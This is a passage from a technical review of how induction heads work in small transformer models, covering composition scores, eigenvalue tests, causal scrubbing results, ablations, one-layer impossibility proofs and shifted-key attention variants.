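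The ratio ranges from 0 to 1, but it is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two random matrices acting on a stream of 768 dimensions score about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. Two heads of width 64 that use exactly the same directions with equal strength score $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$. A higher score requires the weights to concentrate on fewer directions. Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average for random matrices of the same shapes and found that most pairs of heads scored well below it. Most heads therefore read and write in largely separate parts of the stream.

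A software bug distorted the first published diagram of composition between the model's heads, and the corrected version shows more connections. The original diagram showed only K-composition between a single first-layer head, the previous-token head, and several second-layer heads, the induction heads. All the other heads appeared to work alone, much like the heads of a one-layer model.

### Attention on a novel and on random tokens

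On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, the second-layer heads in the diagram often attended to an earlier copy of the token that was about to come next. When a phrase repeats, each token in the repeat attends to the token after its earlier copy, so the attention map shows a line parallel to the diagonal. Elhage and colleagues connected this pattern to the model's predictions by multiplying the output of one of these heads by the unembedding matrix, which measured how much the head raised the logit of the true next token.

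One paragraph is weak evidence, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, especially such a famous one, which the model may have seen in training.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" tested the induction heads on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, repeated three times after a start token. In the second and third copies, the heads attended from each token to the one that had followed its earlier occurrence, even though the sequence looked nothing like the training text.

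Like any behavioural test, this one does not show how the keys come to describe the preceding token. Methods that explain attention by its gradients could miss this too. The gradient of an attention weight $w$ with respect to its own score is $w(1-w)$, which is 0.25 at $w = 0.5$ but about 0.03 at $w = 0.967$. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head that puts nearly all its attention on one token has small gradients on its keys, so these methods may assign little importance to the token that caused the match.

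### The eigenvalue test

The proposed mechanism requires that the matrix $W$ in the induction term match identical tokens and that the head's OV circuit copy. Elhage and colleagues checked both by looking at eigenvalues, as they had done for copying in the one-layer model.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix simply multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. An eigenvector of the full OV table $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ is a weighted mixture of tokens, which might combine several spellings of one word or contrast plural words with singular ones. If its eigenvalue is positive, attending to that mixture raises the logits of the same mixture. A random matrix has many complex eigenvalues and about as many positive ones as negative ones, so a strong excess of positive eigenvalues is unlikely to arise by chance.

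Elhage and colleagues plotted each head by how positive its eigenvalues were for matching and for copying. All the induction heads were in the corner where both sets of eigenvalues were extremely positive.

The test was not circular, even though the researchers had selected these heads for their large K-composition and $W$ is a K-composition term. They had measured K-composition with a Frobenius norm, which does not depend on sign, so a large value could not guarantee positive eigenvalues. Multiplying $W$ by −1 leaves its norm unchanged but reverses the sign of every eigenvalue, giving a head that attends away from matching tokens instead of toward them. The selection also placed no requirement on the OV circuits, which turned out to be positive too.

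A small example shows why, as noted earlier, positive eigenvalues do not prove copying. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV table

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where each column gives the effect of attending to one token. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive. Yet attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 3. The sum of the eigenvalues always equals the sum of the diagonal entries, here 4 − 1 = 3, so positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average. The same problem affects the matching matrix, which could have positive eigenvalues and still match some tokens badly.

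Elhage and colleagues considered other measures, such as how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These measures, and reading the largest entries by hand, also indicated that the heads copy, but none gave a complete definition of copying.

More basically, the eigenvalue test covers only one of the 169 terms in the attention score. It shows that this term has the right form for induction, but not how much of the head's attention the term accounts for.

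### Removing the virtual heads

The weights showed no large V-composition, but 144 virtual heads could still matter together even if each had little effect. Elhage and colleagues checked this with an ablation. Virtual heads exist only as terms in the expanded equation, so there is no single output to set to zero. The researchers instead ran the model several times:

1. They ran it normally and saved all the attention weights.
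2. They ran it again with those weights fixed. They saved each head's output but added zeros to the residual stream in its place, so only the direct path reached the logits.
3. They ran it a third time and added the outputs saved in step 2. Those outputs had come from the token embeddings alone, so the logits now included every head acting by itself. They also saved the new outputs, in which second-layer heads had read what first-layer heads wrote.
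4. They ran it once more with the outputs saved in step 3. This added the virtual heads, which completes a two-layer model.

The drop in loss from step 2 to step 3 measures the contribution of the individual heads. The further drop in step 4, which was small, measures the contribution of the virtual heads. When Elhage and colleagues divided the individual heads by layer, the results suggested focusing on the second layer.

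This ablation is not evidence against K-composition or Q-composition, because both act through the attention weights, which stay fixed at their normal values in every run. A second-layer head therefore keeps the attention pattern that the previous-token head helped produce, even in the runs that leave out virtual heads. The ablation also does not show how much of the second layer's contribution comes from induction, because that layer contains other heads too. Elhage and colleagues note that variants of the method could isolate K-composition or Q-composition.

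### The correction

After publication, the researchers found a bug in a library they had written for fast calculations with low-rank matrices. Chris Olah, a co-author, described the bug in a correction added to the paper.

The bug came from a shortcut that works for eigenvalues. The products $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so one can compute them from a 64 × 64 matrix instead of a 50,000 × 50,000 one. The library applied the same rearrangement to the Frobenius norm, where it is invalid. For example, if $u = (1,0)$ and $v = (0,1)$, then $uv^\top$ has norm 1, but $v^\top u$ is 0.

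For K-composition, the researchers meant to calculate the first of these norms, but in some cases the library calculated the second:

$$\lVert W_Q^{(2)\top} W_K^{(2)} W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)} \rVert_F \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert W_V^{(1)} W_Q^{(2)\top} W_K^{(2)} W_O^{(1)} \rVert_F .$$

(In other cases it moved $W_Q^{(2)\top}$ to the end, with a similar effect.) The second norm is large only if the first-layer head reads from the same directions as the second-layer head's query. In an induction circuit it does, because the previous-token head copies token identities and the induction head's query is matched against them. So the faulty measure responded strongly to induction and filtered out most other composition.

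In the corrected diagram, the connection to the previous-token head is as important as before. The diagram also shows additional composition, mainly that two of the induction heads depend on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens instead of just the previous one.

The effect of this extra head depends on how the induction heads use it. Suppose its output feeds into their keys, it attends equally to the three preceding tokens, and it would add 3 to a token's score if all its attention were on a match. In the text A B C D … A, it adds 1 to the scores of B, C and D, because A is one of the three tokens before each of them. If the previous-token head adds 5 to B alone, B scores 6 while C and D score 1 each, so B remains the prediction and the extra head mainly makes the match less exact.

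An induction head could match more than the current token if its query also carried earlier tokens. Suppose the text contains P A B and later Q A C, and now ends in Q A. A circuit that matches only the current A gives B and C equal scores. If the query and the key at C both also carry Q, the head can prefer C. Elhage and colleagues say the corrected diagram fits their earlier remark that induction heads often use more than the minimal circuit. But a composition score measures only the strength of a connection, so it cannot show whether the added path matches longer phrases or does something else.

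The bug affected only that one diagram, so the attention on random tokens, the eigenvalue test and the ablation are still valid evidence. The argument against circularity also holds, but it is weaker because the faulty measure favoured heads with large eigenvalues, whether or not they were positive. The rearranged product has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the intended one, and a matrix with large eigenvalues must have a large Frobenius norm.

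The ablation separately supports the original claim that the model had no significant V-composition, but the matching claim about Q-composition had no such check.

Induction in this model therefore involves more than one pair of heads, since one previous-token head supplies several induction heads and at least two of those also draw on a second source. Barez and colleagues say that a previous-token head and an induction head are sufficient for induction in the two-layer model, and that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with feed-forward layers. The hand-built circuit shows that one pair is sufficient in principle, but the corrected diagram contains extra connections even in this model, which has only 24 heads.

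### Later two-layer models

Other two-layer models also have more than one previous-token head and more than one induction head. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares the two strongest previous-token heads in a publicly available two-layer attention-only model with its two strongest induction heads. The composition score was high for only one of these pairs, and was also fairly high for many pairs of other heads.

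Yamagiwa and colleagues attribute this to how the score weights directions. Each head reads and writes along many directions with different strengths, and the strongest few can dominate the Frobenius norm. Two heads can therefore score high because they share one strong direction, or low despite sharing many weaker ones. The score can also change when researchers rewrite the weights in an equivalent form, as they often do before analysing a model.

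Their alternative, the projection kernel, measures only how much two subspaces overlap, regardless of strength. It adds up the squared cosines of the angles between them, so for two 64-dimensional subspaces it runs from 0 to 64. If the subspaces share 10 axes and are otherwise perpendicular, the result is 10.

By this measure, both previous-token heads had a strong connection to the best induction head. No other pair stood out, including those between the previous-token heads and the second-best induction head. This cleaner result helps in choosing which heads to investigate, but it does not establish that the model relies on both connections. The projection kernel discards strength, so it would not detect if a head wrote only weakly into a shared subspace and had little effect.

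*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) also uses the Frobenius ratio for a two-layer attention-only model, but its formula does not subtract the random baseline. A pair of heads can therefore have a positive score even if they overlap no more than expected by chance.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters as it learned from ordinary text. The model first learned bigrams and then common longer phrases, as its position vectors became useful. Previous-token heads formed next. Induction heads followed, and in-context learning improved as they formed. Training runs with other random seeds went through similar stages.

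We would expect this order if the induction heads depend on the previous-token heads, but in the simplified model Bietti and colleagues studied, the first-layer head sharpened last. The training data may explain the difference. In ordinary text, the last two tokens together predict the next one better than the last token alone, so a previous-token head can be useful before any induction head exists. In the synthetic sequences Bietti and colleagues used, the first-layer head could do little to improve predictions until the second layer had begun to match.

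## Causal tests of the explanation in small models

The eigenvalue test did not show how much of an induction head's effect the standard circuit explains. To measure this, researchers have to change part of the head's input and see how much worse the model's predictions become. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, sets out a general method for such tests. Redwood applied the method to induction heads in a small model and found that the standard account, taken literally, explained only about a third of their effect.

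### Replacing what should not matter

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about which components of a model matter for a behaviour and what each of them represents. Such a hypothesis implies that some activations can be replaced without affecting the behaviour. If a component does not matter, its activation can be replaced with its activation on any other text. If it matters only through one feature, the other text must have the same value of that feature. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, all at once, and measures the loss, which should hardly change if the hypothesis is right.

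Researchers more often set an activation to zero or to its average than replace it with one from another text. Redwood Research objects that zeroing or averaging tests whether the model would work just as well without the component, while the hypothesis is that the activation carries no relevant information about the current text. An activation from another text keeps its usual size and variation but loses its connection to the right answer.

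The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a hypothetical model that normally relies on one module but has learned to switch to a backup when that module outputs zero. Setting the module's output to zero would make the module look useless, while replacing the output with the module's activation from another text would show that the model depends on it.

Replacement can also lower the score more than deletion does, because later layers may use information from the other text. A low score can therefore result from misleading information reaching the induction head, as well as from the loss of useful information.

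### The simple account recovers 35%

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* studied a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Like Anthropic's small models, the model uses position vectors only for queries and keys. The researchers used attention patterns to identify one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. They measured the loss on web text, at tokens where induction tends to help.

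The model's normal loss on these tokens was 0.160. When the two induction heads ran on an unrelated text while the rest of the model ran normally, the loss rose to 0.213. The difference of 0.053 is the effect to explain, so a scrubbed model with loss $L$ recovers

$$\frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

of it. The result can exceed 100% or fall below zero, so it is not strictly a fraction.

The researchers then gave the induction heads' queries, keys and values separate inputs. As in path patching, which alters the signal along one route between components, they could then test each part of the simple account on its own:

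- If the values come only from token embeddings, the first layer's contribution to them can come from the other text. This recovered 90%.
- If the queries come only from token embeddings, the same replacement should be harmless there. It recovered 51%.
- If the keys come only from the previous-token head's record of the preceding token, everything else in them can come from the other text, including that head's attention weights. This recovered 79%.

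With all three replacements together, the model recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers were not very surprised. Some of those who worked on "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" had guessed roughly this figure when they heard about the experiment.

### What the simple account leaves out

The researchers refined the hypothesis in five steps. The table shows the share of the effect recovered at each step, for each input and for all inputs together.

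| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Every first-layer head contributes through its usual attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Four first-layer heads run normally for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. As 2, but three heads act as if they attend only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
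| 5. As 4, with exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

(The post lists 94% for the keys in the last row, but a later sentence gives 97%.)

Refinement 1 accounts for the many first-layer heads that attend partly to the current token and so add a transformed copy of it to the residual stream. If a head gives half its attention to the current token A, the stream contains $e_A + \tfrac12 W_{OV} e_A$, and the induction heads can learn to read the sum. The test of the simple account kept $e_A$ but replaced the second term with a transformed copy of an unrelated token, which distorted the query. Refinement 1 takes the transformed copies from the right tokens. It still takes the attention weights from the other text, so the hypothesis covers where each head usually attends but not how its attention varies with the text.

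Refinement 2 expands the window to the current token and the two before it. The researchers suspected that induction heads respond more strongly to X A B … X A, where two tokens match, than to a match on A alone. This was the smallest set of positions they tried that captured nearly all of the gain. The researchers also suggest that the earlier context might affect which B tokens the heads copy at all, so the gain does not prove that the heads compare longer phrases.

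Refinement 3 concerns three first-layer heads that often attend to every copy of the current token. For example, at the last "Democratic" in a text, one of them attends to every "Democratic". First-layer heads read only token embeddings, and in this model their values contain no position, so attending to any copy writes the same thing as attending to the current token. Attention weights from another text break this equivalence because they point to the wrong positions. Running these three heads and the previous-token head normally for the queries and keys raised recovery to 91%, but it made the hypothesis much less specific because the four heads could now pass on any information.

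Refinement 4 starts again from refinement 2 and makes a more specific claim about the three heads. It splits each head's output into what the head would write if it attended only to the current token and an error term, then takes the error term from the other text. Recovery was 86%, so most of these heads' contribution is a transformed copy of the current token.

The last refinement accounts for the fact that the previous-token head does not always attend one place back. In "I've", the tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe into two tokens, and the head skips both to attend from "ve" to "I". After "a" or "an" it attends two places back, and at a full stop it often attends more than usual to the current token. The researchers used a short list of such cases to sort positions into typical and atypical, and took the head's attention weights only from positions of the same type. They describe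 this two-way split as clearly too simple, but it raised recovery to 89%.

Recovery rose by 54 points from the simple account's 35% to the result with refinement 5, and 37 of those points came from refinements 1 and 4. These two refinements mostly correct the description of how the circuit represents tokens, and the circuit still compares the current token with the one before each candidate. Refinement 2, which lets more context affect the match, added 14 points. The split depends partly on the order of the refinements, but it suggests that the basic rule is right and that recovery was low because the simple account describes the rule's inputs too narrowly, not because the circuit mostly uses a different algorithm.

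Previous-token heads can fit their definition even more loosely. Some four-layer attention-only models can complete argument names in Python documentation. After a function with the arguments A, B and C, and documentation lines for A and B, the model predicts C. To do this, it must store at C, in the function's argument list, the information that B came before it, even though a comma separates them. In one such model, patching experiments, which swap activations between a normal prompt and an altered one, trace this information through two heads in successive layers. The first copies B's identity to the comma, and the second copies it from the comma to C. Both attend to the last few tokens, and sometimes the current one, rather than only to the token immediately before. The first also works as an induction head elsewhere in the same prompt. This circuit explains the behavior only partially,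 since it recovers at most half of the model's performance.

### Does the choice of text decide the result?

Redwood Research's percentages apply only to tokens where induction is useful, which may favour the hypothesis. To choose these tokens, the researchers compared two simple predictors of what follows a given token A. One used only how often each token follows A in general. The other also made a token B more likely each time B had followed A earlier in the same text, and less likely each time something else had. If the second predictor did better on average after A, they put A on the list. They then tested the model wherever a listed token was the current token, whether or not induction predicted the next token correctly.

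The researchers reply that testing on selected tokens is equivalent to testing a weaker hypothesis on the whole dataset, one that makes no claim about the other tokens. They guess that other ways of choosing the list would give similar results. Scoring every token lowers the recovered share, but they do not report by how much. The 35% and 89% therefore apply only to the selected tokens, and it remains open how well the hypotheses describe the same heads on other tokens. The researchers think these heads probably do other things besides induction.

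The recovery percentage also depends on the baseline. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defines recovery relative to the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the model's predictions, which is much higher than the loss of a model without working induction heads. If the shuffled loss were 5, for example, the simple account would recover more than 99% instead of 35%, with the same predictions. The narrower baseline in the induction experiment makes it a more demanding test, but recovery figures from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

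Even a high score would not prove a hypothesis. The score compares average losses, so a scrubbed model can score well while making its mistakes in different places than the original model. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method cannot reject every wrong hypothesis.

### Several heads in each layer

Redwood Research tested one previous-token head and two induction heads. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) examined how the heads connect in a model with more of both. Each sequence contains two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model must give that character's label. The labels change at random between sequences, so the model has to find the answer in the current sequence.

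The model has two attention layers with eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. It reaches 99.99% accuracy, compared with 50% for choosing at random between the two labels. Singh and colleagues mostly studied how the circuit forms, by holding activations at chosen values during training. Their evidence about how the heads are connected comes mainly from ablations of the trained model.

All eight second-layer heads showed some induction behaviour, but removing any one of them had almost no effect, except for the strongest. Accuracy was about 98% both without the strongest head and with that head alone. Ablating one head at a time would therefore have missed most of the induction heads, because the remaining heads make up for the loss.

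Singh and colleagues conclude that the heads contribute additively. When they switched heads on one at a time, from strongest to weakest, the loss fell at every step, and the same happened when they left out the strongest head throughout. This shows that each head helps, but not that the effects on performance add up exactly, since two groups of heads may each reach 98% alone and their combined performance cannot exceed 100%. Models with only one working second-layer head throughout training also learned the task, though more slowly, so it does not require several heads.

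The first layer had three previous-token heads. Here too, removing them one at a time made only one look important. Singh and colleagues then kept only one first-layer head and one second-layer head at a time, and fixed the second layer's values at their normal level so that the removals could affect only its attention. One previous-token head supported three induction heads, another supported two, and the third supported only the strongest. The best pair reached 90% accuracy by itself. A previous-token head can therefore serve several induction heads, and vice versa. The composition score identified the most important connections in this model but was much noisier overall.

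The other five first-layer heads had a different role. The table shows the model's accuracy after Singh and colleagues removed one group of first-layer heads and kept either the second layer's attention weights or its values from a normal run.

| First-layer heads removed | Attention weights kept | Values kept |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

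The previous-token heads affect almost exclusively where the second layer attends, while the other five heads affect what it copies (V-composition). Elhage and colleagues found little V-composition in their model. In Redwood Research's model, first-layer heads also affected the values, but token embeddings alone still recovered 90%.

These ablations set outputs to zero, a practice Redwood Research criticises, so the figures may overstate how much information the five heads supply. The 34% accuracy is below the 50% expected from choosing between the two labels at random, even though the second layer still attended to the right places. Removing all eight first-layer heads under the same conditions gave 55%. The previous-token heads' output therefore seems to interfere with copying when the other five heads are missing, as Singh and colleagues also suspect.

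### Matching random vectors

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* uses sequences of random vectors instead of words or labels, so a model cannot solve the task by memorizing which tokens go together. In the run that the paper examines most closely, each sequence has eight vectors of 16 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The final vector, the query, is a noisy version of an earlier vector, with a correlation of $1/1.2^2 \approx 0.69$. The model must predict a fixed linear function of the vector right after this match. The matching vector has the same distribution as the others, so only its correlation with the query identifies it.

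The model has two layers with nine heads each, and unlike the models in the previous tests it includes feed-forward blocks. The researchers gave every head three scores, each an attention weight between 0 and 1:

- The previous-token score is the average attention to the vector one place back.
- The match score is the query's attention to the vector after the hidden match.
- The repeat score measures prefix matching on a repeated sequence of vectors.

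With nearly uniform attention, as at the start of training, the paper's formulas give about 0.34, 0.13 and 0.09 for the three measures. At step 120, no head stood out. By step 200, when the two layers had taken on the roles described earlier, the best scores on all three were close to 1. Attention maps averaged over all nine heads in each layer showed the same roles, so the result did not depend on one unusual head per layer.

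Attention scores cannot show that the second layer reads what the first layer wrote. A transfer experiment gives some evidence about what the trained layers do. The researchers froze the inner layers of a trained model and retrained only its input and output embeddings on the character-and-label task from Singh and colleagues. The retrained model reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation that a new model needed. The frozen layers had therefore learned something that also works on inputs other than random vectors. However, those layers included the feed-forward blocks, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the two kinds of head.

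The researchers also studied a simplified model in which the previous-token head was exact and fixed, copying was fixed, and only the matching weights could learn. In successful runs, the gap between the true match's score and the other scores, which is β in the hand-built circuit, kept growing, so attention kept getting sharper. They proved, under several technical conditions, that the size of the matching weights grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps. This result shows how the second half of the circuit can form when the first half is perfect, but the previous-token head that Redwood Research tested regularly departed from its rule.

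## One attention layer: why it fails and how shifted keys repair it

In the circuits described so far, a first layer records at each position which token came before it. A transformer with a single attention layer has no earlier layer to do this, so it computes the key at B from only B and its position, and the query at the second A from only A and its position. According to Muşat and colleagues, induction takes two layers because B and the second A initially share no information.

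Four short texts turn this into a proof for a model with one head and no feed-forward block.

| Text | Correct next token |
|---|---|
| A B C D A | B |
| C D A B A | B |
| C B A D A | D |
| A D C B A | D |

The gap is the logit of B minus the logit of D. It must be positive for the first two texts and negative for the last two. The softmax makes the gap equal to the sum of $r\,u$ over all positions, divided by the sum of $r$, where $r$ is the exponential of a position's attention score and $u$ is the effect of its value on the gap. The sum of $r$ is positive, so the gap has the same sign as the sum of $r\,u$. The query is the same in all four texts, so each position's $r\,u$ depends only on its token.

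Now add the totals of the first two texts. Between them, position 1 holds A once and C once, position 2 holds B once and D once, position 3 holds C and A, and position 4 holds D and B. Exactly the same is true of the last two texts, so the two sums are equal. But one should be positive and the other negative. The head must get at least one of the four texts wrong, however wide it is and however precisely it computes. (The direct path from the final A adds the same constant to the gap in every text, and the argument still goes through.)

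This argument can fail for a larger layer. Two heads are enough for these four texts, and a feed-forward block after the attention could combine information that the head brought in separately. A more general proof has to allow for both.

### A proof by communication

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, give such a proof. They define the task for a sequence $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$ of tokens from a finite alphabet. At every position $i$, the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of $\sigma_i$:

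$$\tau_i = \sigma_{j_i+1}, \qquad j_i = \max\{\,j < i : \sigma_j = \sigma_i\,\}.$$

If there is no earlier copy, it must output a special symbol.

The proof compares this task with a two-player game. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, $f_1, \dots, f_k$. Bob has a number $i^*$ between 1 and $k$ and wants to know the bit $f_{i^*}$. Alice doesn't know $i^*$ and may send Bob only one message, which must be at least $k$ bits long. If it were shorter, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would give the same answer for both even when $i^*$ is a position where they differ.

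Alice and Bob can turn the game into an induction problem with the three symbols 0, 1 and ?. They form the sequence

$$e_1\, f_1\, e_2\, f_2\, \dots\, e_k\, f_k\; ?$$

of length $n = 2k+1$, where Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to ? and every other $e_i$ to 0. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 0 1 ?. The final ? has one earlier copy, and the token after it is Bob's bit, here 0. A transformer that solves the induction task therefore gives Bob his answer at the last position.

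Bob can't run the transformer himself because he doesn't have Alice's tokens. But at the last position, each head computes only a ratio of two sums, and both sums split by player:

$$Y = \frac{N_A + N_B}{Z_A + Z_B}.$$

$Z_A$ is the sum of the exponentiated scores of Alice's tokens, and $N_A$ is the sum of their value vectors weighted by those exponentials. $Z_B$ and $N_B$ are the same sums over Bob's tokens and the final ? token. In one layer, the key and value at $f_i$ depend only on $f_i$ and its position, and both players know that the query comes from the ? token, so Alice can compute her two sums without knowing $i^*$.

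She sends Bob the logarithm of $Z_A$ and the average $N_A/Z_A$, which has $m$ coordinates, where $m$ is the model's dimension. If the transformer gives the same outputs when every quantity is rounded to $p$ bits, Alice needs only a number of bits proportional to $p$ for each coordinate. In an appendix, Sanford and colleagues show that if she rounds to an error of $2^{-3p}$, Bob's result is off by at most $2^{-p}$.

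With $h$ heads, the whole message takes at most $C\,hmp$ bits for some constant $C$. It must also contain at least $k$ bits, so

$$hmp \;\ge\; \frac{k}{C} = \frac{n-1}{2C}.$$

The product of heads, dimension and precision has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the text.

The proof doesn't extend to two layers because it requires Alice to work alone. After a previous-token head has run, the vector at $f_i$ also contains $e_i$, which only Bob knows. Two layers can solve the task with a constant number of heads, constant dimension and precision of order $\log n$ if the alphabet has at most $n$ symbols. Doubling the length of the text then adds a fixed amount to the required size, while for one layer it doubles the lower bound.

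### What the bound leaves open

The theorem holds for any functions that produce the queries, keys and values, as long as each reads only one token and its position, and for any function that turns the attention result into an output. It therefore covers any positional scheme that meets this condition and any feed-forward block after the attention. It holds even with a vocabulary of three symbols.

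The proof requires the model to be right on every sequence. A one-layer model could fail on Alice's random bits and still predict ordinary text quite well, for example by using the skip-trigrams that Elhage and colleagues found.

The theorem also does not rule out exact induction on short texts or in wide layers. The one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues trained had 12 heads and a dimension of 768. At 16-bit precision, $hmp$ is 147,456, while a context of 2,048 tokens holds only 1,023 of Alice's bits. The theorem therefore can't explain why those models formed no induction heads.

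The solutions that the lower bound permits look nothing like an induction head. For example, a single head could attend equally to all positions and have position $j$ write its token, numbered 0, 1 or 2, multiplied by $3^j$. The average is one number whose base-3 digits give the whole text, and the output function can read the answer from them. This takes about 1.6 bits of precision per token, so the lower bound is correct up to a constant factor. But training would probably not find such a solution.

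Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, tested what models learn in practice. They trained models with about 20 million non-embedding parameters on random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, in which a repeated token always had the same successor. An ordinary one-layer model with a dimension of 1,024 struggled to learn the task, while a two-layer model learned it perfectly. Both had feed-forward blocks.

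### Chained lookups

A lookup can start from the result of another lookup. In the text B C A B A, the last A leads to the B that followed the earlier A, and this B leads to the C that followed the first B. Plain induction is the 1-hop task, this example is 2-hop, and the k-hop task chains k lookups.

*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) proves that a one-layer attention-only transformer with $k$ heads cannot solve the $(k+1)$-hop task. Unlike the communication proof, this one holds for any dimension and precision, and the texts can be short. For 12 heads, texts of 51 tokens over five symbols are enough to rule out 13 hops.

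The proof encodes parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. For two bits $x_0$ and $x_1$, the text is

$$a \;\; x_0 \;\; b \;\; (1-x_0) \;\; ? \;\; s \;\; ?$$

where $s$ is $a$ if $x_1 = 0$ and $b$ if $x_1 = 1$. The first hop goes from the last ? to $s$. The second goes from $s$ to whatever followed its earlier copy, which is $x_0$ after $a$ and $1-x_0$ after $b$. If both bits are 1, the text is a 1 b 0 ? b ?, and the hops lead to b and then to 0, the correct parity. Longer encodings add one block of tokens and one hop for each further bit. In all of them, each position depends on at most one bit.

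We now multiply the logit of 0 minus the logit of 1 by the softmax divisors of all $k$ heads. This leaves the sign of the difference unchanged and turns it into a sum of products. Each product has $k$ factors, and each factor depends on one position, so no product can depend on all $k+1$ bits. We then add the results for all possible inputs, with a minus sign wherever the parity is odd. Flipping a bit that a product does not depend on leaves the product unchanged but reverses its sign in the sum, so its contributions cancel in pairs. The total is therefore zero, but in a correct model it would be positive.

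The four texts at the start of this section are an instance of the same argument, with one head and two bits: whether A comes first or third, and whether B or D comes second. They also show that plain induction needs at least two heads, whereas the theorem gives a lower bound of only one. Rajaraman and colleagues note that the number of heads in known one-layer constructions grows exponentially with the number of hops, and they leave open the gap between these constructions and the lower bound.

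Their model has no feed-forward block and computes its answer as a linear function of the heads' outputs. Sanford and colleagues allow any output function, but their proof has to count bits, so neither theorem implies the other.

Extra layers help much more than extra heads. Once each position has stored where its lookup leads, the next layer can follow that lookup and read where the destination's own lookup leads, so each further layer can double the number of hops. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) proves that, in a faster variant of attention, a number of layers proportional to $\log k$ suffices for k hops.

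Trained models often fail to use their depth. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 language models with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters and gave them a two-step question. Three sentences state people's birth years, three more say that someone was born in the same year as one of those people, and the question asks for a birth year. Guessing among the three years is right 33% of the time. No model reliably did better, although the 8-billion-parameter models have 32 layers. The transformers of that size reached about 50% accuracy when given the sentences alone, but they lost most of this advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of other text surrounded the sentences.

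### Smeared keys

Both proofs assume that a key reads only one token. Olsson and colleagues removed this restriction to test whether induction heads cause in-context learning. They gave each head $h$ one extra trainable number $\alpha^h$, and mixed each key with the one before it:

$$k_j^h \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h .$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. If the weight is close to 0, the key at B is almost entirely the key of A. The second A can then attend to B without needing an earlier layer, and the head still copies B because the values are not shifted.

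The mixture has to weight the previous token much more heavily than the current one. In the hand-built example BOS A B C D A, with a match score of 5, an equal mixture gives B and both copies of A a score of 2.5 each, so each gets about 31% of the attention. With a weight of 0.1 on the current token, B gets 93%, and with a weight of 0 it gets 97%, the same as in the two-layer circuit.

One-layer models developed in-context learning with smeared keys, but not without them. In models with two or more layers, smeared keys made it appear earlier in training than usual. Olsson and colleagues expected both results if induction heads produce most of the improvement. They rate the evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where other mechanisms could exist alongside induction heads or replace them later in training.

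Another reason for caution is that smearing lets any head match on a mixture of two tokens, and some heads could use this for something other than repeated text. For instance, a one-layer head could learn a fixed association with a pair of tokens instead of a single one. The experiment ties in-context learning to keys that contain two tokens. Induction is the most obvious use of such keys, but there may be others.

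### Shifting keys and values separately

Xu and colleagues extended the idea to values. In their KV shifting attention, each head uses

$$\hat K = \alpha_1 K + \alpha_2\,\mathrm{Shift}(K), \qquad \hat V = \beta_1 V + \beta_2\,\mathrm{Shift}(V),$$

where Shift moves every row one place later and puts zeros in the first place. The four coefficients are trainable and start between 0 and 1, with each pair summing to 1. An induction head needs $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$, so that it matches on the previous token, and $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, so that it copies the current one.

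Xu and colleagues prove that one such head of width $d$ computes their version of the induction task exactly. Their target is a softmax average over earlier tokens, like the one Wang and colleagues used, with a small penalty for distance. The corresponding construction from ordinary attention is only approximate and needs two layers. It also needs a width of $2d$, because the residual stream has to hold both the previous token and the current one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove that ordinary attention can't do better.

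On the random sequences described above, a one-layer model with shifted keys and values learned the task perfectly, and much faster than an ordinary two-layer model with twice as many parameters. Giving the ordinary model four layers did not make it learn faster. When Xu and colleagues cut the dimension to 8, the ordinary two-layer model did very poorly, which fits the argument about width. They also trained models to memorise about 200 fixed three-token sequences. Shifting made no difference there, so it does not improve performance on every task.

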